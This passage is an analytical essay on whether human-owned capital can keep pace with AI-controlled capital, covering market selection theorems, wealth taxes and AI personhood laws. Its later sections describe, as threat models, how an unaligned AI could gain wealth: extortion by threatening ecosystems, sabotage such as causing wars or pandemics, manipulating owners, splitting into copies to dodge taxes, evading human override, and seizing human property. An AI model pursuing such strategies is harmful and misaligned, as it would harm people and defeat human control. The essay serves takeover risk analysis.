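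Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, make the same point about a 1991 paper by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann. The earlier paper argued that overconfident traders could gain wealth as a group even though nearly every one of them lost ground. Blume and Easley answer that this works only with an infinite number of traders. Any finite group that invests this way eventually loses its share. AI-controlled funds that take too much risk could still pull ahead for a while, but not if they were copies of one model that all bet on the same coin. They would then all be ruined by the first tails. (These are risks to the investor's own money. Risks that endanger other people raise a different problem.)

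### Does the market pick the winners?

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, describes a 1992 theorem by Blume and Easley about which investors end up with the wealth. If all investors save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody invests that way, the people who predict best don't necessarily end up with the wealth. Trammell and Patel rely on a result of this kind and also assume equal saving rates and equal access to investments.

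In Sandroni's model, investors choose how much to save, and among equally patient investors the most accurate predictors do best. As *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* points out, if everyone's beliefs in this model are correct, everyone survives, including investors who don't follow the Kelly rule. A cautious investor can save more as well as hold safer assets, so caution alone doesn't drive her out. This weakens Trammell and Patel's claim that the winners have to be Kelly-like investors, but not their claim about patience.

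Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that under certain conditions an investor's survival depends entirely on patience and accuracy. Their later survey combines the two in a survival index:

survival index = log(β) − belief error

The discount factor β is the weight the investor gives to satisfaction next year relative to satisfaction today. In the simplest example, she saves a fraction β of her wealth each year and consumes the rest. The belief error is zero if she knows the true probabilities and grows as her beliefs get further from them. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with a share of zero.

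Suppose two investors bet once a year on the 60% coin. One knows the true odds and consumes 3% of her wealth a year, which gives her an index of about −0.030. The other wrongly believes that heads comes up 70% of the time, which lowers his index by about 0.023, but he consumes only 0.5% of his wealth a year. His index is about −0.028, slightly higher than hers, so in the long run her share of their combined wealth falls toward zero.

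If human owners and AI-controlled funds use the same AI, they presumably have about the same beliefs. Errors in those beliefs then favor neither side, and the more patient side gains a growing share of wealth. The parity claim therefore implies that humans' share will shrink if the most patient AI is more patient than the most patient human.

These theorems describe the very long run. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) found that selection is "excessively slow" when investors differ only in their beliefs about economic growth. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor who is persistently wrong take over the market. In the coin example, the patient investor needs about 240 years to double his wealth relative to hers. Differences in spending alone can shift wealth much faster. After about 23 years, someone who consumes 3% of their wealth a year has half as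 much as an otherwise identical investor who consumes nothing.

The index assumes that investors can trade on every possible outcome, that the economy doesn't grow without limit, and that investors live forever. When some outcomes can't be traded, over-optimistic investors may push asset prices so high that well-informed ones prefer to spend their money now and are driven out. In an economy that keeps growing, Blume and Easley find that how quickly the appeal of extra spending fades also affects who survives. If the economy grows at 25% a year, an investor with γ at 2 falls behind an equally patient and accurate one with γ at 1 by about 12.5 points a year. This would be a serious disadvantage for humans with ordinary tastes if the appeal of extra spending didn't fade in the same way for AIs.

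Death can also stop markets from shifting wealth to the best investors. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new investors keep arriving and the best forecasters die before their accuracy has made them rich. Prices in the model depend on people who were right in the past. An AI-controlled fund could run for centuries and earn the full reward for patience if each new model it adopted kept the same aims. A human family could do so only if its heirs were as patient as its founder.

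### Trusts, taxes and minimum spending

Trammell and Patel note that families can already force heirs to be patient by setting up trusts that leave them wealth without the right to spend it quickly. An older English device, the fee tail, tied land to a family line even more tightly, until most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. Trammell and Patel expect demand for such commitments to grow, and an ever larger share of income to go to the families that use them. AI could help, because people may find it easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit themselves or their children.

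A trust of this kind could slow human spending enough to close most of the growth gap. But if no living person can overrule the AI that enforces a dead founder's wishes, nobody can stop it when it makes a mistake or pursues its own aims, and the capital is no longer under human direction. A safer design would let the heirs replace the AI and change its investments, and would bar them only from spending above a limit. A court or other outside body would still have to enforce the limit if all the heirs wanted to break it.

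Governments could instead slow the growth of the biggest savers' wealth. Trammell and Patel recommend a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They admit this would discourage saving and so slow growth, which depends on saving in a fully automated economy. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal payments, wouldn't discourage saving, but they think capital would still end up concentrated.

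These taxes are meant to limit inequality among humans, so their effect on the growth gap between humans and AIs depends on who pays. If humans consume 3% of their wealth a year and AIs consume nothing, a 3% annual tax on AI-controlled capital alone would close the gap. The same tax on everyone would slow both sides equally and leave the gap unchanged, while a tax on human fortunes alone would widen it. An AI might also avoid rates that rise with wealth by dividing its money among thousands of copies, each holding just less than the threshold.

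Capital can also move to countries that don't tax it. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, she can send all her new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5% return, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country holds twice as much of her capital. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. A country that attracted capital this fast might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, so Trammell and Patel think a lasting tax would need worldwide coordination.

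Trammell and Patel's last proposal is to extend the minimum spending rule for foundations to individuals. A minimum of 5% a year would stop the most patient owners from growing ever richer relative to everyone else. If the rule also covered AIs, an AI that wanted to save for the distant future would have to spend some of its wealth now on what it ultimately values. But they warn that people might try to "spend" on things that are really investments, such as research. An AI could do the same by claiming that it wanted faster chips for their own sake. And if the rule covered only humans, it would make the most patient human owners, who have the best chance of keeping up with AIs, fall behind.

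Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum spending rate, to keep people from using up the capital that they and their heirs will always have to live on. A limit of 1% of wealth a year would reduce consumption's contribution to the growth gap to at most 1 percentage point. The woman with $100 million could still spend $1 million a year, but a household with $500,000 and no wages could spend only $5,000.

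## Advantages that cannot be copied: threats, scruples, coordination and law

According to the parity claim, only supervision and consumption can sustain a growth gap. The claim fails if an AI can profit from something that a human owner with equally good AI couldn't or wouldn't do. Christiano's list of ways strategy-stealing might fail includes several possible examples.

Some of these advantages would raise an AI's growth rate year after year, while others would let it take wealth from humans once. A single seizure can raise its share of wealth as much as a century of faster growth. If AI-controlled capital held 1% of all wealth and took a tenth of everything humans own, its share would jump to 10.9%. If it instead grew 2 percentage points a year faster than human capital, the same rise would take about 125 years.

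### Harming or misleading the owner

Unlike software that invests for itself, a human owner needs food, clean water and a tolerable climate. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could therefore win concessions by threatening the ecosystems people depend on. The owner can't make the same threat, however good her AI is. But machines depend on power stations, chip factories and long supply chains, and Christiano concedes that this may be the greater weakness. For now it probably is, since data centres would soon stop running without people, who could survive the loss. That protection would weaken as robots took over maintenance.

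Defending people costs money. If the woman with the $100 million fund spent $200,000 a year on guards and a safe house, her fund would grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Christiano writes that, in the extreme, people could go into cold storage and be revived later. He thinks most people would be very unhappy if this were necessary, but that it almost certainly won't be.

A rival could also change what the woman wants without harming her. If a persuasive stranger convinces her to sell a steelworks for half its value, her loyal AI may warn her but will help with the paperwork if she insists. An AI-controlled fund has no owner to persuade, though someone might still deceive the AI. Losing 5% of her fund this way once every ten years would reduce her annual growth by about half a percentage point.

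Christiano's defence is for people to talk to others only in very controlled settings. He admits that they may refuse, because giving up human contact is a much greater sacrifice than staying away from physical danger. A milder defence would be to delay the owner's large instructions by a week while a second AI explains why she might be making a mistake. This would require monitoring and delay, which are already included in the parity claim.

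### Threats and deliberate damage

Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's wealth and an AI holds 1%, and the AI threatens to destroy everything unless humans agree to an even split. This example, which is close to one of Christiano's, shows why a majority can't always copy a minority. Humans gain nothing by making the same threat, because they would destroy 99 times as much of their own wealth as of the AI's. Giving in would leave them with 50% of the total, so if they care only about their expected wealth, they should refuse as long as they put the chance that the AI would carry out the threat below about 49%.

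Ruining the world would also destroy the AI's own 1% and leave few paperclips, so the AI has to convince people that it would carry out its threat. It might change its own code so that it can't back down. Humans could also commit in advance to never paying, and if the AI believed them, it would have no reason to make the threat. Christiano has no strong view on how serious a problem such threats are, but he can imagine them being a big one. A successful threat takes wealth once, though the AI may well try again.

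An AI could also profit by actually causing harm. A commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is more or less totally false, arguing that unaligned AIs could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that would hurt humans and their aligned AIs much more than the unaligned AIs. A human owner's AI could think of the same plan, but the owner would reject it because she, her family and her customers live in the world it would damage.

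Damage can raise an AI's share of wealth even if it makes the AI poorer. If a disaster destroyed 30% of human-directed capital and 10% of AI-controlled capital, the AI-controlled share would rise from 1% to almost 1.3%. To reach half of all wealth, the AI would have to destroy about 99% of what humans own and lose nothing itself. But an AI that wants paperclips cares about how many it can buy, and 1% of a healthy economy may buy more than half of a wrecked one. Damage would be more profitable if the AI bet on falling prices beforehand, bought assets cheaply afterwards, or got rid of the people who could take its capital away. An AI couldn't earn these windfalls steadily for decades, because there would soon be little left to damage.

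Timing makes such strategies harder to match. One reader of Christiano's post imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys. If one shoots first, the other sees the strategy too late to copy it. The human majority doesn't have to wait and could stop a hostile AI before it acts, but people may not know that the AI exists.

### Risks that fall on everyone

The recklessness Christiano describes involves profitable strategies that endanger everybody, such as rushing out a dangerous technology, rather than staking too much on a coin toss, which risks only the investor's own money.

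Suppose a single AI-controlled fund adopts one of these strategies, which adds 2 percentage points to its annual return but carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that wipes out all wealth, including the AI's. After 50 years there is about a 60% chance that the disaster hasn't happened, in which case the fund has grown 2.7 times as much as the others. Any one human owner could keep up by doing the same, but not all of them could. If 100 funds did it, each adding a separate 1% risk, the chance of disaster would be about 63% in the first year alone.

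Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much for human survival, because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Wei Dai replied that Christiano should then have listed agents who want extinction as a separate case, and Christiano agreed that this might be worthwhile.

Smaller risks may matter more for investment returns. A company that spends less on safety earns more every year as long as somebody else pays for the accidents. Courts can make the company pay, but only up to what it owns. If a company has $1 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the company's own expected loss is only about $10,000. Many human shareholders have taken advantage of this too, so it widens the growth gap only if AI-controlled funds are more willing to do it or harder to punish.

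### Scruples and cooperation

Some owners would refuse a profitable strategy because they find it wrong. Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gather resources might involve creating large numbers of computer programs that suffer. An AI might even choose a cruel method so that humans wouldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible. Unless the cruel method was also among the most profitable, it would presumably be a poor choice, because the AI would be giving up returns to deter competitors.

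If an owner's scruples reduce her return from 12% to 11.5%, after 50 years she has about 22% less than she would have had. An AI with scruples of its own would lose a similar amount. Her loss also depends on how many other investors share her objection. If most investors avoid a business, those who remain have less competition and can earn more from it.

Easier cooperation among AIs could produce a more lasting advantage. Suppose that 3 of the 12 percentage points a fund earns each year come from joint projects with other funds. If one in ten of these projects collapses because the owners can't agree on how to divide the gains, each fund loses 0.3 points a year. AIs that all have the same goal, such as making paperclips, don't care which of their funds gets the money, so they can avoid these disputes.

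Human owners could copy some of this by forming joint companies or letting their AIs negotiate for them. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient agreements eventually, since otherwise everyone would prefer some change. Dai thought this assumed that coordination is easy in the long run, and he wasn't convinced that it is. AIs with different aims would also have to bargain, and they would have as much to disagree about as two human families.

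Human control itself causes part of the difficulty. If the woman can overrule her AI, other funds can't fully rely on its promises, because she might cancel the deal next week. An AI that nobody can overrule may be able to make firmer promises. She could reassure her partners by signing a binding contract, where she currently has an advantage over AIs.

### What the law gives human owners

Unlike an AI, a human owner can go to court when somebody takes her money. AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons.

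The Utah Code's chapter *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids the state's courts, legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so the ban covers the legal status companies have. The Idaho Code's section *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, but does not affect existing companies. A Tennessee law from April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service.

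These three provisions don't expressly forbid an AI to own property, but they seem to imply a ban, because ownership is a legal right. An Ohio bill would expressly prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed the bill and a court challenge to Utah's law as pending in June 2026.

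A federal appeals court touched on the question in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), a copyright case in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a work. The court held that an author must be human. It reasoned partly that the Copyright Act is written for authors who can hold property, which a machine can't do, according to the law firm Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025). The decision interprets one statute and doesn't settle what legislatures may allow in future.

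An AI without legal title to its money risks losing it whenever someone with a better claim finds it. If courts or banks permanently froze 2% of AI-controlled funds each year, AI-controlled capital as a whole would grow about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, enough to cancel a 2-point growth advantage over human-owned capital. If the frozen money went to human owners, AI-controlled capital would fall behind.

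### Companies without people

An AI that controls a company can avoid many of these problems, because the company is a legal person even though the AI isn't. AI Frontiers notes that the new state laws don't address whether an AI may run a company.

Delaware, where 68% of the Fortune 500 had their legal home in 2022, may soon explicitly allow an AI to manage a company. A draft law would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the company would need no directors or employees, but would need one member, either a human or another company, to provide its capital. State officials would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial, and the law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it. Legislators are due to consider the draft in January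 2027.

The member would generally not be liable for the company's debts unless the member failed to keep it adequately funded or used it to commit fraud or break the law. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. Delaware's secretary of state says the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

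A company of this kind could hold either human-directed or AI-controlled capital. The capital is still human-directed if a human member can withdraw the money or replace the manager. If the member is instead a company run by another AI, a human owner may not be able to do either.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further with a draft law for a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that this would give AI a master key to the financial and political system, and that prison can't deter a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make such companies easier to govern, because the state could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. The draft may be less radical than Milei suggests, since Lopušek, in the Slovak blog post *Neľudská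 osoba*, reads it as still requiring a human administrator and keeping directors liable.

Capital can also come under an AI's control without new laws or disloyal AI. In one example from the debate over Trammell and Patel's essay, a philanthropist creates a foundation to advance science and lets AIs govern it, because he considers them more reliable than human trustees. The foundation keeps the patents on its discoveries and reinvests the income. The AIs own nothing and do what the founder asked, but he no longer has a say if he changes his mind.

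### Stopping a strategy instead of copying it

Human owners don't have to match a strategy if they can ban it. For example, they could agree to shut down any unaligned AI, as Rohin Shah noted in his summary of Christiano's post. A ban is the natural response to threats, sabotage and recklessness, which most people don't want to copy or let others use.

Governments could also restrict ordinary investment by AIs or tax AI-controlled capital more heavily. AI Frontiers opposes a general ban on legal personhood for AIs but suggests that narrower rules, such as barring them from bank accounts or the stock market, would be a better way to keep them from accumulating too much influence. An AI that had to invest through a human front would have worse access to investments than almost any human owner.

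A ban works only if people can detect the strategy and agree to enforce the rule. Hidden AI-controlled capital would escape the ban, as would capital in a country that welcomed it. Milei, for example, promised to leave AI unregulated and offered low corporate taxes along with his new kind of company. If AI-controlled funds could evade a law that human owners obeyed, it would hold back only the human owners.

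The majority also needs real power behind its laws. Mowshowitz thinks the main world powers could impose large taxes on capital if they chose to, but he doubts that voters would still control that choice once they had lost their economic and military importance. Humans are therefore most able to stop AI-controlled capital while it is small. If a growth gap caused by consumption or slow approvals lasted long enough, humans could also lose the legal advantages that had protected them.

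### Would AIs respect human property?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would have good reasons to leave human property alone even if they didn't share human values. An AI that wants paperclips could earn wages and buy them. An attempt to seize power might fail or be discovered too early, and war destroys wealth that trade would preserve. AIs would also benefit from stable laws. People over 80 could hardly defend their savings by force, but others don't confiscate those savings, partly because everyone would wonder who was next. Barnett thinks AIs would be wary of allowing such confiscation for the same reason, since they become obsolete too.

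Barnett's critics replied that AIs might obey the law only until they could safely break it, and might gain more by dividing human wealth among themselves than by trading with humans. Barnett doubts that all AIs would join one coalition against people, although he expects some to coordinate much better than people can. One critic had the impression that divisions within the stronger group had often failed to save the weaker one in the past.

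Barnett's argument is about whether humans can keep what they own, not whether they can keep their share of total wealth. He suggests that AIs might lawfully become vastly richer than humans, so human owners could fall far behind even if he is right about property. A critic answered that people could train other AIs to compete for the same work, which would limit what any AI could earn, but only if the competing AIs really worked for people.

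Mowshowitz collects several more pessimistic views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects that property ownership has not been robust to such large changes in the past. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expects humans' share of capital to fall to zero along with their share of the means of violence, after which humans would lose control of the state that enforces their property rights.

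Mowshowitz thinks AIs might take human property while continuing to respect one another's. He says groups that were rich but otherwise powerless have often lost their property this way. This possibility is a serious problem for Barnett's argument about precedent, because the line between humans and AIs is easy to draw. An old AI might not feel threatened by a rule that allowed property to be taken only from humans, but it would have more reason to worry if the rule applied to anyone who was no longer useful.

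The temptation for AIs to seize human wealth also depends on how much humans still own. If humans hold 1% of all wealth, seizing it would make AIs only about 1% richer, which may not be worth the disruption, but if humans hold half, it would double AIs' wealth. Human owners who had matched the returns of AI-controlled capital for a century, while losing their political and military power, may therefore be in more danger than owners who had already fallen behind.

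### Which of these are costs of human control

Several of these advantages arise because human owners supervise their AI or consume part of their returns. An owner who checks her own instructions for signs of manipulation is paying for supervision. One who pays for guards or refuses dirty money is spending part of her return on something she wants, as she would if she bought a house by the sea. Other losses would remain even if she trusted her AI completely, never interfered and spent nothing.

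| Advantage of AI-controlled capital | Main effect on wealth | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Human fragility | Yearly cost of protection | Consumption, except for what threats extract |
| Manipulation of owners | Occasional losses, plus the cost of checks | Supervision |
| Scruples | Lower yearly return | Consumption |
| Threats by a minority | Seizure | Separate |
| Profit from damage | Windfall or larger share | Separate |
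| Recklessness | Higher yearly return until disaster | Separate |
| Easier coordination | Higher yearly return | Partly supervision, otherwise separate |
| Unequal legal rights | Depends on the law, and now favours humans | Separate |

One could count every refusal to copy an AI's behavior as a form of consumption, including the refusal to endanger the world. The claim that human owners can match AI returns would then hold without exception, but it would be much less informative. Safety also doesn't fit well under consumption. A single owner can decide whether it is worth giving up 2 percentage points of return a year, but if all owners chose the extra return, they probably wouldn't survive to use it.

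A gap between human owners and AI-controlled capital could therefore have causes other than supervision and consumption. The most dangerous of these look to be extortion, sabotage and making others bear one's risks, which are already crimes or grounds for a lawsuit when people do them. How much an AI could gain from them depends more on whether anyone can still enforce the law against it than on how well human owners invest.
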